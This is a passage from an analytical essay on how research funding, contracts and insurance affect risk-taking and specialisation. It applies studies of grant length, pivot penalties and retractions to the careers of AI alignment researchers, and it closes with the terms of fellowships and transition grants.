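| Failure, success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

Ordinary performance pay gives 4 for each success. The contract for explorers pays nothing for an early success alone, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays more for failing twice than for succeeding and then failing. The agent in this model is indifferent to financial risk, so the payment for failure is purely an incentive. An agent who shirked to collect it would give up much of the chance of earning the large reward for two successes. Manso found that paying for early failure makes sense only when the new method is especially likely to fail at first. When early failure is less likely, the contract avoids rewarding early success and pays well for later success. Economists have since tested contracts of this kind in the laboratory.

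The contract works only if the agent believes the second payment will come. Manso showed that a series of short contracts can't reproduce it, and that short contracts sometimes can't encourage exploration at all. With the figures above, they work only if exploring takes less than about 28% of the effort of the conventional method. This is a serious argument against funding new agendas one year at a time. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking, but it also encourages people to stay with what they know. It can therefore be worth promising to keep somebody even when letting them go would later look more efficient. Manso gives academic tenure as an example.

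He also considered principals who see the agent's actions imperfectly. They should pay partly for actions and partly for results, and rely more on actions as their view improves. This suggests that close employers and distant funders differ by degree, with most real ones somewhere in between.

The model is too optimistic for displaced specialists, though, because its agent can return to the conventional method after exploration fails, with the same chance of success as before. Specialists who have lost part of their fallback need more protection than that agent does.

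### Researchers who know their own odds

Researchers also differ from one another. The survey *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) found that professors' ratings of the risk in their work covered almost the whole scale, and that those who took risks in their personal lives tended to see their research as riskier. Insurance could be less necessary if the people who choose risky agendas are those who mind the risk least. But Gross and Bergstrom point out that differences known only to the researchers lead to adverse selection, which makes rewards harder to design, especially when effort is also hidden. They think this probably happens in science too, but they haven't modelled it.

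A hypothetical fund for displaced specialists shows what could go wrong. It is open to 100 researchers who each earn $100,000 a year. Half work on thriving agendas and have a 5% chance of losing their post this year, and half work on fading ones and have a 25% chance. Anyone who loses their post loses the whole year's pay, which the fund replaces. If the fund can't tell the two groups apart and everybody joins, it must charge each researcher $15,000 to break even.

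If the usefulness of income is again its square root, a researcher on a thriving agenda would pay up to $9,750 for this cover. That is nearly twice the $5,000 it costs to insure them, but less than the $15,000 the fund charges, so they don't join. The fund then has to charge $25,000. Researchers on fading agendas would still pay that, so the fund survives, but it insures only them.

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses insurers who face this problem. They can offer a cheap policy with so little cover that people who expect a loss would rather pay more for full cover. In this example, the cheap policy could replace only about a quarter of a year's salary. Researchers on thriving agendas would therefore be mostly uninsured, although they would pay the fair price for full cover.

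An employer or funder could avoid this by enrolling everyone automatically, or enrolling people when they first choose an agenda, before they know more about its prospects than the fund does. If donors paid for the fund, researchers wouldn't have to decide whether cover was worth the price. But generous cover might influence who enters risky agendas. Manso left open how to write a contract that attracts creative people without also attracting conventional workers and shirkers.

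### Researchers who care about the work

Among their smaller simplifications, Gross and Bergstrom assume that risky projects are no more tiring than safe ones. They note that if risky projects are more tiring, the conflict between effort and risk gets worse. Skilled researchers can often salvage something useful from a failed project, though, which makes failure less damaging.

Researchers' stake in the impact of their work probably matters more. The researchers in Gross and Bergstrom's model care about professional rewards and leisure, whereas somebody who believes their work could help prevent a catastrophe may need less incentive to do it. Suppose such people find effort half as burdensome, so that its disutility in the example is 0.05e² instead of 0.1e². Solving the equations again raises productivity from 0.203 to about 0.246, close to the maximum. Pay for a null result rises from a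 third of average pay to nearly 60%. A community of committed people can insure its members much better because it has less need to tie their pay to results to motivate them.

### Risk-taking without insurance

A field could also keep taking risks without protecting any of its members. In O'Connor's simulations, a few very successful laboratories could spread risk-taking through the students they placed. Fiercer competition made this more likely because fewer laboratories below the very top placed students. In one set of runs, risky and cautious science prevailed equally often, even though risky projects earned an average of 0.5 units of credit per round and cautious projects earned 0.8.

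In those runs, between about a quarter and a half of the risk-taking laboratories had no chance of success, depending on the settings. If a real field worked this way, the researchers who had needed insurance would already have left, and funders could see plenty of bold research and wrongly conclude that researchers didn't need insurance.

Insurance wouldn't necessarily keep risky research going either, since a guaranteed salary doesn't make it easier for students to repeat a supervisor's success. O'Connor also warns that her model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly enough to get a job, which may favour dependable projects. Funders could relieve that pressure directly by giving new researchers more time to show results.

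## Experiments and comparisons: what people attempt when failure is cushioned

Economists can partly test whether more time or milder consequences for failure change what researchers attempt by giving people different kinds of protection and observing what they do. Manso's theory predicts that people will explore more when they are not penalised for early failure and are well rewarded for later success.

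Most of the tests measure risk-taking, meaning how likely a person's chosen project is to fail. Specialising is a separate choice about how much time and skill to put into one line of work. A researcher can take risks without specialising, by trying one odd idea after another, or specialise safely, by spending a career on a method that everyone already trusts. The case for narrow specialisation therefore needs evidence that protection affects how narrowly people work, not just how much risk they take.

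### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory directly. They recruited 379 people through a laboratory at Harvard Business School, and in the main experiment each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In every round the player chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar, from about six million possible combinations.

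The previous manager had left a letter describing a recipe that made a decent profit in the business district. He had never tried anywhere else. The best location was outside the school, but it called for a cheap, sweet, pink product, almost the opposite of his recipe. Anyone who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other settings to match the old profit, so exploring was likely to reduce profits at first.

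Ederer and Manso randomly gave each player one of five pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Players | Choices outside the business district, first ten rounds | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 82% | over 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the game | 71 | 47% | 45% |
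| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The players who earned half of their later profits and faced no threat did best. Their stands made an average of 111 francs (the experiment's currency) a round, against 102 for players on a fixed wage and 96 for players who earned half of all profits. They were also paid less than either of those groups. They kept up their effort in the first ten rounds, when they earned nothing, spending longer on decisions than the fixed-wage players and taking notes about as carefully as the players who earned half of all profits.

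This scheme cushioned early failure only in the sense that early success paid nothing either. A researcher can't live without pay for years. The nearest equivalent in a real career would be a modest salary that doesn't depend on results, followed by good rewards for later success.

The fixed wage was full insurance, since players received the same whatever they did. These players seem to have explored somewhat more than those who were paid half of all their profits, although with about 50 players in each group the difference could be chance. They were also less careful. Fewer of them kept good notes, and they spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 for players whose pay depended on profits. Among the fixed-wage players, 65% of those who took more care finished at the school, compared with 47% of the rest, but that gap could also be chance. A secure salary may suit alignment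 researchers better, since they presumably care more about AI safety than the players did about selling lemonade.

### The threat of dismissal and a payment to soften it

In the last two schemes, the game ended after ten rounds unless the player had made at least 800 francs, which was possible without leaving the business district. Under this threat, players explored about as little as those who earned half of all profits, even though they received no direct pay for their early profits. A researcher on a one-year grant is in a similar position if renewal depends on early results and a familiar method will produce them.

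Some players under the threat knew that they would receive a golden parachute of 250 francs, worth $2.50, if the game ended early. A stand making 111 francs a round would have earned its manager about $5.55 in the second half, so the payment replaced a little under half of that. The payment raised the share of early choices outside the business district from 47% to 59%, which restored about a third of the exploration that the threat had removed.

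The payment made people bolder, but it is less certain that it made them more successful. The final percentages in the table leave out players whose game ended early (13 of the 71 without the payment and 21 of the 78 with it). If all of these players count as failures, success falls to roughly 37% without the payment and 47% with it. Ederer and Manso made a similar check by comparing where every player stood after ten rounds, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

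Removing the threat worked better than compensating people for it. If the same holds in research, a guaranteed three-year grant should encourage more exploration than three one-year grants with severance pay, though with a greater risk of moral hazard.

The threat affected cautious people most. Ederer and Manso measured each player's attitude to risk separately and found that, without the payment, the more risk-averse players explored less and were less likely to find the school. With the payment, the difference in exploration was small and could have been due to chance. They acknowledge that some other trait linked to risk aversion may explain the pattern, because risk aversion can't be assigned at random. But if the pattern is real, short grants make everyone a little more cautious and also leave the risky agendas to people who don't mind risk, who may not be the best at the work.

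The pay scheme itself may also have given players a hint, since someone who learns that only later profits count might guess that there is something worth finding. Ederer and Manso therefore showed another 70 people two of the schemes and had them roll a die to decide which one they would get. Of those who rolled the scheme based on later profits, 69% finished at the school. This was a lower share than in the main experiment, but Ederer and Manso judge that their result holds up. They also found that tolerance of early failure encouraged exploration in a second game, about prospecting for gold.

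The laboratory experiment leaves out most of what makes research specialisms hard to insure. Players spent about an hour, earned $24 on average and could change location without retraining. Ederer and Manso also made exploring worthwhile by ensuring that a better strategy existed, which nobody can guarantee for an alignment agenda.

Huang and two colleagues registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (2025), planning to recruit at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026. The American part covers only the three schemes without a threat of dismissal. The Chinese part covers all five, but with the same number of players per scheme as the original experiment, so it may again be too small to show whether a payment on dismissal leads to more success.

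### Why longer grants changed little for most professors

Professors have real careers to protect, but few funders would award them grants at random as an experiment, so Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest American research institutions, in fields from engineering to history. Each professor read about a grant with a randomly assigned size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years), then picked the two most important changes it would allow from a list of five: take on riskier projects, work faster, move to projects less related to current work, enlarge ongoing projects, or make results more reliable.

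Just over half of the professors chose riskier projects, but the length of the grant made almost no difference to that share. Doubling the length is estimated to raise it by less than one percentage point, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of three. Doubling the length did lower the share who chose to work faster, by about four points.

The effect of doubling a grant's length on willingness to take risks was about seven points larger for professors with tenure than for those without. Myers and Tham concluded that grant length and job security complement each other. Time to fail is of little use to people who face a review of their own post before the grant ends. Myers told Nature in 2024 that a professor on a one- or two-year contract has to perform within that time, whether the grant lasts five years or ten.

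Independent alignment researchers are hard to match to any one group in the survey. Like untenured professors, they have no permanent post. But the professors in the survey drew only about 16% of their salary from grants and similar temporary money, so a longer grant protected their projects much more than their income. For a researcher who lives on a grant, a longer one also secures their income for longer. The survey may therefore understate the effect of longer grants in alignment, especially for people working outside universities. An employee on a short contract at an alignment organisation is closer to the untenured professors, and a long grant to the employer may not make them any bolder.

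Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. On average, they would accept roughly $50,000 less to extend a grant by a year, which is a small amount to give up for security when the grants averaged about $780,000. However, more risk-averse professors valued time more highly. A funder who offers smaller, longer grants might therefore change who applies more than what any one applicant does, by attracting cautious people whom short grants deter.

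Myers and Tham describe small, long grants as resembling a form of insurance. Among about 222,000 grants to these institutions between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. This rarity limits what anyone can learn from records of real grants, which is partly why Myers and Tham used hypothetical ones.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only about 3% of the professors who were emailed completed it, although those who did were similar to the rest in funding and publications. Professors predicted what they would do with the money, but they might act differently if they had it. And because everyone had to pick exactly two changes, the answers show which priorities moved ahead of others, but not whether a long grant would increase the total amount of risky research.

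### Biologists with a long leash

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the best-known comparison of real researchers, compares two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically pays for a defined project for three to five years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit, appoints a person for five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient and its second much stricter, which is close to what Manso's theory recommends. If HHMI drops someone, it funds them for two more years while they look for money elsewhere.

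Azoulay and colleagues begin with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it eventually won him a share of a Nobel prize. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not got strong results in time. The story shows that some people will take a large risk without insurance, but we rarely hear about scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed.

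Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the study included 393 prizewinners and followed 73 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI investigators before appointment, then compared how each group's work changed.

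Appointment to HHMI was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that investigators were pursuing riskier projects, and as some evidence that HHMI hadn't simply picked rising stars.

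The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by about two fifths. Riskier projects could produce this pattern if complete failures never led to a paper, but so could more money, better students or citations attracted by HHMI's prestige. Azoulay and colleagues tried to examine these other explanations, but HHMI provides long appointments, a lenient first review, freedom and resources as a package, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from protection against failure. It also involves scientists who had already done very well. HHMI appoints only people who have tenure or are on track for it, so they are most like the professors in the later survey who responded to longer grants.

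*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) provides newer evidence on the NIH side of the comparison. It measured the riskiness of NIH grants in four ways, including how far the investigator moved from earlier work and how far the research stood out from the rest of its field. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even after allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators. This supports the claim that ordinary grants penalise risk, most heavily for people with the least to fall back on, but it doesn't show what those people would have attempted with more protection.

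### Does protection make people bolder or narrower?

The boldness of a research project can vary independently of its narrowness. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, mapped biomedical chemistry using about 6.5 million article abstracts. They counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article, and sorted the chemicals into clusters that roughly matched subfields. A scientist could introduce a new chemical, link two chemicals from the same cluster for the first time, link two from different clusters for the first time, or return to a link already reported. About 86% of the links in published work were repeats.

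New links between chemicals in the same cluster were rarer than new links between clusters, and papers that made rare kinds of link had higher but less predictable citation counts. Articles by winners of the most elite prizes more often introduced new chemicals and made new links within a cluster. A chemist can therefore take a considerable risk without leaving their subfield, much as a specialist in sparse autoencoders does by testing an unlikely idea about them.

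Foster and colleagues also estimated whether taking such risks earns researchers more citations on average. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.4 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.0, and papers with a new chemical 12.9. To match the average for repeating known links, a project seeking a new link must therefore be at least 76% as likely to be published as one that repeats them, and a project seeking a new chemical at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues thought real projects probably fall short of this, but they couldn't check because failed projects produce no abstracts. If they are right, some narrow research is less rewarding on average for the person doing it than safer work, and a cushion would have to make up for that as well as for the unevenness of the rewards.

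The evidence on protection from failure looks quite different when judged by how narrowly people specialise. Players in the lemonade experiment had no skills to deepen, and Ederer and Manso counted moving away from the familiar location as exploration. A player who stayed there and perfected the old recipe was specialising in a sense, but was taking little risk.

Myers and Tham measured changes of direction separately from risk. About a third of the professors said the grant would lead them to projects less related to their current work, and the length of the grant had no detectable effect on that share. Doubling the money raised the share who would enlarge ongoing projects by about two percentage points and lowered the share who would move in new directions by about one, though the second change could be due to chance. A larger grant may therefore keep people in their specialism a little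 longer.

The HHMI investigators moved away from narrow specialisation. After appointment, the keywords on their papers became more likely to change, and a wider range of journals cited them. One explanation is that HHMI funds people and lets them take the money wherever their interests lead. The NIH pays for a particular project, so leaving it partway is difficult. Researchers can leave a specialism more easily when their funding follows them than when it is tied to a project.

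When a specialist's agenda collapses, cover is of little use unless it follows the person. Such cover could encourage people to specialise, because they would know they could leave, but it could equally encourage them to move on before they had mastered anything. The HHMI comparison can't distinguish between these effects, because HHMI's investigators had all established a specialism before they were appointed.

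The portfolio argument depends most on how narrowly newcomers choose to train. A funder could study this choice by promising a random half of its new researchers a year of retraining money if their agenda loses its backing, and recording how much of their time each group spends on a single agenda. If half of the unprotected group specialised, the funder would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60% in the protected group, so several funders would probably have to run the experiment together.

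## Publication records: what it costs to change specialism

A funder who wants to insure specialists needs to know how much specialists lose when they have to change specialism. Publication records help measure this because they track millions of researchers across topics and show how often other scientists cited their work. The records don't include salaries or job offers, but citations influence both.

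### Measuring how far someone has moved

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, judged how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by looking at the journals it cites. They counted how often the author's papers from the previous three years had cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists:

pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

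where u and v are the two lists of counts. The fraction, known as the cosine similarity, is 1 when both lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times. A new paper that cites A three times and B four times has a pivot size of 0. If it instead cites B eight times and an unfamiliar journal, C, six times, the fraction is (40 × 8) / (50 × 10) = 0.64, so the pivot size is 0.36. If it cites only C, the pivot size is 1.

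Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied viruses in camels and bats scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new coronavirus. Another, who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, scored 0.51 for a paper on a vaccine. Someone who had modelled urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the disease's spread.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, those with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time and those with the largest 2.2% of the time. Average citations fell too, from about 30% above the norm for the field and year to about 55% below it.

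These figures leave out papers that no journal accepted. To see how much that matters, Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints, papers posted online before publication. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest were. Including unpublished papers would therefore widen the gap in these figures.

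About a third of the gap, however, seems to come from differences between researchers, because those who pivot furthest tend to have fewer hits whatever they work on. Among papers from 2010, the estimated difference in hit rate between a pivot size of 0 and a pivot size of 1 is 7.8 percentage points. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers, the difference fell to 5.3 points.

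In another sample, the penalty within a person's own work was about a quarter smaller when the comparison was limited to papers in the same journal. Some of the loss may therefore come from pivoting papers appearing in less prominent journals, but most of it remains within the same journal.

New researchers also face the penalty. The estimated loss within a person's own work is 5.0 points for people in their first three years of publishing and 3.1 points for those who have published for at least ten years, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that experience reduces the loss. Hill and colleagues found the penalty in 93.5% of the 153 fields they tested, and in most of them it has grown over time. Inventors' patents show the same pattern.

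### When a line of work loses its basis

Many researchers in these records chose to move, perhaps because a new topic looked promising. Retractions are a closer comparison for a specialist whose agenda collapses. When a journal retracts a paper because its results are unreliable, everyone who was building on it suddenly has less evidence to support their work.

Hill and colleagues identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not helped to write it. They compared them with 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and who had published about as much and as often. They measured how each person's work changed after the retraction and subtracted the change in the comparison group. This removes fixed differences between individuals and any trend that affected both groups.

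| Change after the retraction, relative to the comparison group | Cited the paper at least once | Cited it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 164,988 | 18,505 |
| Pivot size | up 0.025 | up 0.037 |
| Hit rate | down 0.4 points | down 0.7 points |
| Hit rate, counting only the first two years of citations | down 0.7 points | down 1.1 points |
| Citations, as a share of the field's average | down 4 points | down 6 points |

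A fall of 0.4 percentage points means one fewer hit in every 250 papers, a very small loss for any one researcher. It is much smaller than the gap between 7.4% and 2.2%, mainly because most of these researchers hardly moved. The retractions raised the average pivot size by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the raw gap compares people who stayed almost exactly where they were with people who left nearly everything behind.

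The loss was large for the distance moved, though. If the 7.8-point difference held evenly along the scale, a pivot of 0.025 would lower the hit rate by about 0.2 points, but these researchers lost twice that. Scaled up to a full pivot, their loss would be about 16 points, or 19 for those who had cited the retracted paper more than once. Most researchers couldn't lose that much, because their hit rates are far below 16%, but the figures do suggest that being pushed out of a line of work lowers the hit rate more than an ordinary move of the same length.

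Averages can also hide a few large losses. If only a tenth of the researchers had to change course and the rest carried on as before, those affected would have moved by 0.25 each and their hit rate would have fallen by 4 points. Hill and colleagues' averages can't show whether this happened, but people who had relied more on the retracted paper did move further and lose more.

The two-year figures are larger because they count only the first two years of citations, which reduces a distortion. Other scientists may have stopped citing the affected researchers' earlier papers once the retraction cast doubt on the topic. That would make their work before the retraction look worse than it was and hide part of the decline.

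Moving is probably not the only thing that hurt these researchers, since some of their knowledge had also lost its value. A smaller analysis by Hill and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. It covered 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited psychology papers from 2008 whose results failed to replicate in a well-known project in 2015. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. If the whole fall came from moving, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but the result would make sense if the collapse of a line of work hurt people who stayed as well as people who left. Even if retraining helped someone learn a new method, it couldn't make their old results useful again.

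A specialist whose whole agenda collapsed might lose more than these researchers did. Someone who cited a retracted paper once may have needed it for a single paragraph, whereas a specialist in sparse autoencoders may use them in every project. The analysis also measures the quality of later papers, so the estimated loss leaves out anyone who stopped publishing after a retraction. On the other hand, a retraction can make people suspicious of everyone working in the same area, while the failure of an agenda pursued honestly need not damage anyone's reputation.

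The analysis excludes the retracted papers' own authors because a retraction affects them directly. *The Retraction Penalty* measured that effect using citation records from the Web of Science. The average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers, about 26 per author, together lost another 2.36 a year. A failed agenda may likewise lower people's opinion of its founders' earlier work. But a retraction often involves error or misconduct, so the comparison probably exaggerates what founders lose when a reasonable idea doesn't work.

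### Larger teams, new colleagues and grants

Hill and colleagues also looked for conditions under which researchers could pivot without a penalty. They studied the pandemic, when scientists from many fields turned to the same problem at once. COVID-19 papers had 28% more authors than was typical for their fields, and those authors were unusually likely to work with new people.

Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results, but the pivot penalty remained regardless of team size, whether the team included newcomers, or whether the paper acknowledged a grant. Hill and colleagues still found a substantial penalty when they controlled for all of these at once, along with the researchers' age and past success. Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so in this part of the work Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals published hits.

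The penalty appeared less consistently in papers about COVID-19. Larger pivots were associated with worse results in about 60% of fields, compared with nearly 90% for other papers from that year. Journals may be more open to newcomers when a topic is in high demand, but some fields produced so few COVID-19 papers that chance could explain much of the difference.

The result on grants is weak evidence on whether retraining grants would work. Hill and colleagues could see whether a paper acknowledged a grant, but not whether anybody had paid its author to spend six months learning the subject first. Most grant-supported papers also involved small pivots, as one would expect if funders pay for particular agendas. Co-authors more closely resemble what an employer could provide, but writing one paper with a new colleague differs from spending a year in that colleague's team.

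### Physicists who changed direction and did better

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They compared each physicist's first eight papers with their last eight, again using cosine similarity but counting branches of physics instead of journals. Physicists who had changed direction more were more likely to have seen their citations rise, and the average rise was larger. Productivity didn't depend on how far they had moved.

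The pattern held when Yu and colleagues compared consecutive sets of eight papers, and when they adjusted for differences in citation rates between branches of physics. They report correlations of 0.78 and 0.92 between change of direction and the chance of a rise in citations. But they grouped physicists by how far each had moved, so the correlations measure how regular the trend was across groups, not how reliably a change of direction would help any one physicist.

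Both studies could be right, because they measure different stages of a move. Suppose a physicist publishes eight papers on one topic that get the average number of citations, and then switches. The first two papers on the new topic get half the average, and the next six get one and a half times as many as the average. Hill and colleagues would count the first two as large pivots that did badly. They would count the next six as smaller pivots that did well, because by then more of the physicist's recent work is on the new topic. Yu and colleagues would average all eight new papers and find a large change of direction with citations up by 25%.

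On this reading, a pivot harms a researcher's publication record at first but benefits those who can wait. That would strengthen the case for temporary support. However, Hill and colleagues also found the penalty when they compared each paper with everything its author had written before, so an initial dip is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

Selection probably explains much of the rest. A physicist who changed direction and then stopped publishing would not have reached 16 papers, and one who left physics for biology may have disappeared from physics journals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this survivor bias. People whose early papers attracted few citations may also have had more reason to move and more room to improve. The study therefore describes physicists who established themselves in a new area, but an insurance fund would have to support people before anyone knew whether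 they would succeed.

Diversifying, or adding a second topic without giving up the first, seems to carry a much smaller penalty. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2019), in *Diversification versus specialization in scientific research*, examined 17,698 Italian science professors who had published in at least two fields. They treated the field with most of a professor's papers as the core and compared the typical citations of papers inside and outside it. The core papers did better for only 51.1% of the professors. The share ranged from 57.1% in chemistry to 46.1% in industrial and information engineering, and there was no clear difference in mathematics and computer science.

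These professors, however, could choose which outside projects to join, often with partners who already knew the field, and could return to their core subject afterwards. Abramo and colleagues' figures therefore don't show how much researchers lose by leaving a specialism for good, but they do suggest that a partial hedge requires little sacrifice. A specialist who joins a colleague's project on another agenda once a year may lose few citations, and would have some contacts there if the main agenda failed. The figures don't show whether the professors would have done deeper work in their core subject if they hadn't spent time on outside projects.

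### A penalty before there is a career to lose

If the pivot penalty came entirely from leaving behind skills, contacts and a reputation built over many years, people at the start of their careers should hardly face it. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

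Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the language of research abstracts. They allowed for grades, test scores, previous university, research experience and demographic characteristics. The average change of subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15.0%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on the four-point American scale would have had the same effect.

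Among students who enrolled, those who had changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were on average 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had stayed in the same subject. They published and were cited about as much, and were no more likely to have exceptional success that might have compensated for the risk. Xiang and colleagues don't claim that changing subject caused the slower progress. Their data cover one university, and committees had already turned down the applicants who looked weakest.

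A letter of recommendation from someone in the new field may remove most of the penalty in admissions. The estimated penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with at least one referee who had published in the subject they wanted to enter. The difference was not statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure of distance, but it was on both of their alternatives. Committees may also be responding to the applicant's experience rather than the letter itself, because getting such a letter usually requires having taken a course or worked on a project in the field.

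For a displaced researcher, the equivalent would be someone respected in the new agenda who knows their work and will vouch for it. This is one possible argument for mentorship, since a salary alone would not provide such a contact. But the admissions result is only suggestive, and someone with ten years of publications may depend less on a referee than a student does.

### Specialists when a field speeds up

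These studies concern what researchers lose by leaving a specialism, but researchers also need to know whether specialising helps them until they leave. In *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili argue that this depends on how quickly the field is changing. They compared theoretical mathematicians who concentrated on a narrow area with others who worked across several. They used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment, because it suddenly released much new knowledge, more in some areas of mathematics than in others.

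Generalists did best where change was slow, and specialists gained the advantage where it sped up. *Can specialization foster creativity* (2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests a reason. In a slow field, specialists tend to reuse familiar ideas in familiar ways, whereas generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When many new ideas arrive at once, researchers need deep knowledge to see which of them could lead to something useful.

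The mathematicians received new results that they could add to what they already knew, so their experience seems to favour narrow specialisation in alignment when changes in AI also build on what specialists know. For example, if somebody discovered a better way to train sparse autoencoders, a specialist's experience would help in judging which uses had become practical. If a different method replaced sparse autoencoders altogether, much of that experience would lose its value. AI is changing quickly, so both kinds of change are likely. They would make specialists more productive while their agenda lasts but also more likely to have to leave it.

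### Short moves and misleading citations in alignment

Many moves between alignment agendas are smaller than the large pivots in these records. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who switched from one of 22 broad fields to another, such as from physics to biology, were about 40% less likely to write a hit paper. An interpretability researcher who moves from sparse autoencoders to probes should lose much less, because they keep the same programming tools, much of the same mathematics and many of the same colleagues. A researcher in agent foundations who starts running experiments on language models faces something closer to a change of field, and may have to learn to write efficient machine-learning code from scratch.

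These moves would be hard to measure by the journals that researchers cite, because much of machine learning appears in conference proceedings, and publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who never changed topic but always cited the latest conference would seem to pivot every year. Hill and colleagues suspect this explains why three small branches of computer science, including distributed computing, showed no pivot penalty. The larger branches did show one, so there is no good reason to think computer scientists are exempt.

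When an entire alignment agenda closes, its researchers may also be able to move together and keep some of their collaborators and readers, while someone who leaves alone has to find new ones. The collapse of an agenda could therefore set each person back less than an equally large change of specialism made alone, unless they all end up competing for the same few posts.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer. A paper showing that a method fails may get few citations even if it is useful, and a technique can be widely cited because it improves commercial products. But employers and funders look at publication records, so the pivot penalty is a better guide to researchers' livelihood stake than to their impact stake.

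To judge how a move would affect their impact, researchers should compare what they could achieve after moving with what they would achieve by staying, which may be close to nothing if the agenda has failed. In that case, someone who was half as effective on a promising agenda as they had once been on the old one would still be right to move, even if their next few papers did badly and their chances of a permanent job fell.

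## Surveys and programme records: who carries the risk in alignment

How long a researcher can keep publishing weaker papers on a new agenda depends partly on what their employer or funder owes them when work on the old one stops. In alignment, these obligations differ greatly between employees, fellows, independent grantees and doctoral students.

### What employers and funders owe

Employees usually have the strongest claims, though these depend on their contracts and their country's employment law. In Britain, an employer who makes someone redundant after two years' service must give them notice and redundancy pay. American employers can usually dismiss people without either, but their former staff can often claim unemployment benefits. An organisation can transfer someone to another team only if it works on several agendas and still has the money.

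Fellowships end on a fixed date, however the fellow's research agenda is going. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, offered each fellow $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks in the summer of 2026, along with housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of its fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's September 2026 programme lasts 10 weeks and pays $5,000 a month, and extensions pay $7,680 a month. A fellow on that programme who gets the longest extension therefore has an income for a little over 14 months. Fellows have to apply for the extension, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and the benefits MATS advertises don't include a payment for anyone who finishes without a job.

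Independent researchers live on grants they apply for themselves. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* sets out typical terms. BlueDot gives people between $20,000 and $200,000 to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. The agreement states that the recipient is not an employee, worker or contractor. Recipients report every week and regularly discuss with BlueDot whether to continue, change or narrow their plan, so they can drop a failing agenda partway through. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money. Like unemployment benefit, the grant supports people only while they need it. But recipients can't save that money for the next time they lose their income, and since they have no employer, they usually don't build up a right to state benefits either.

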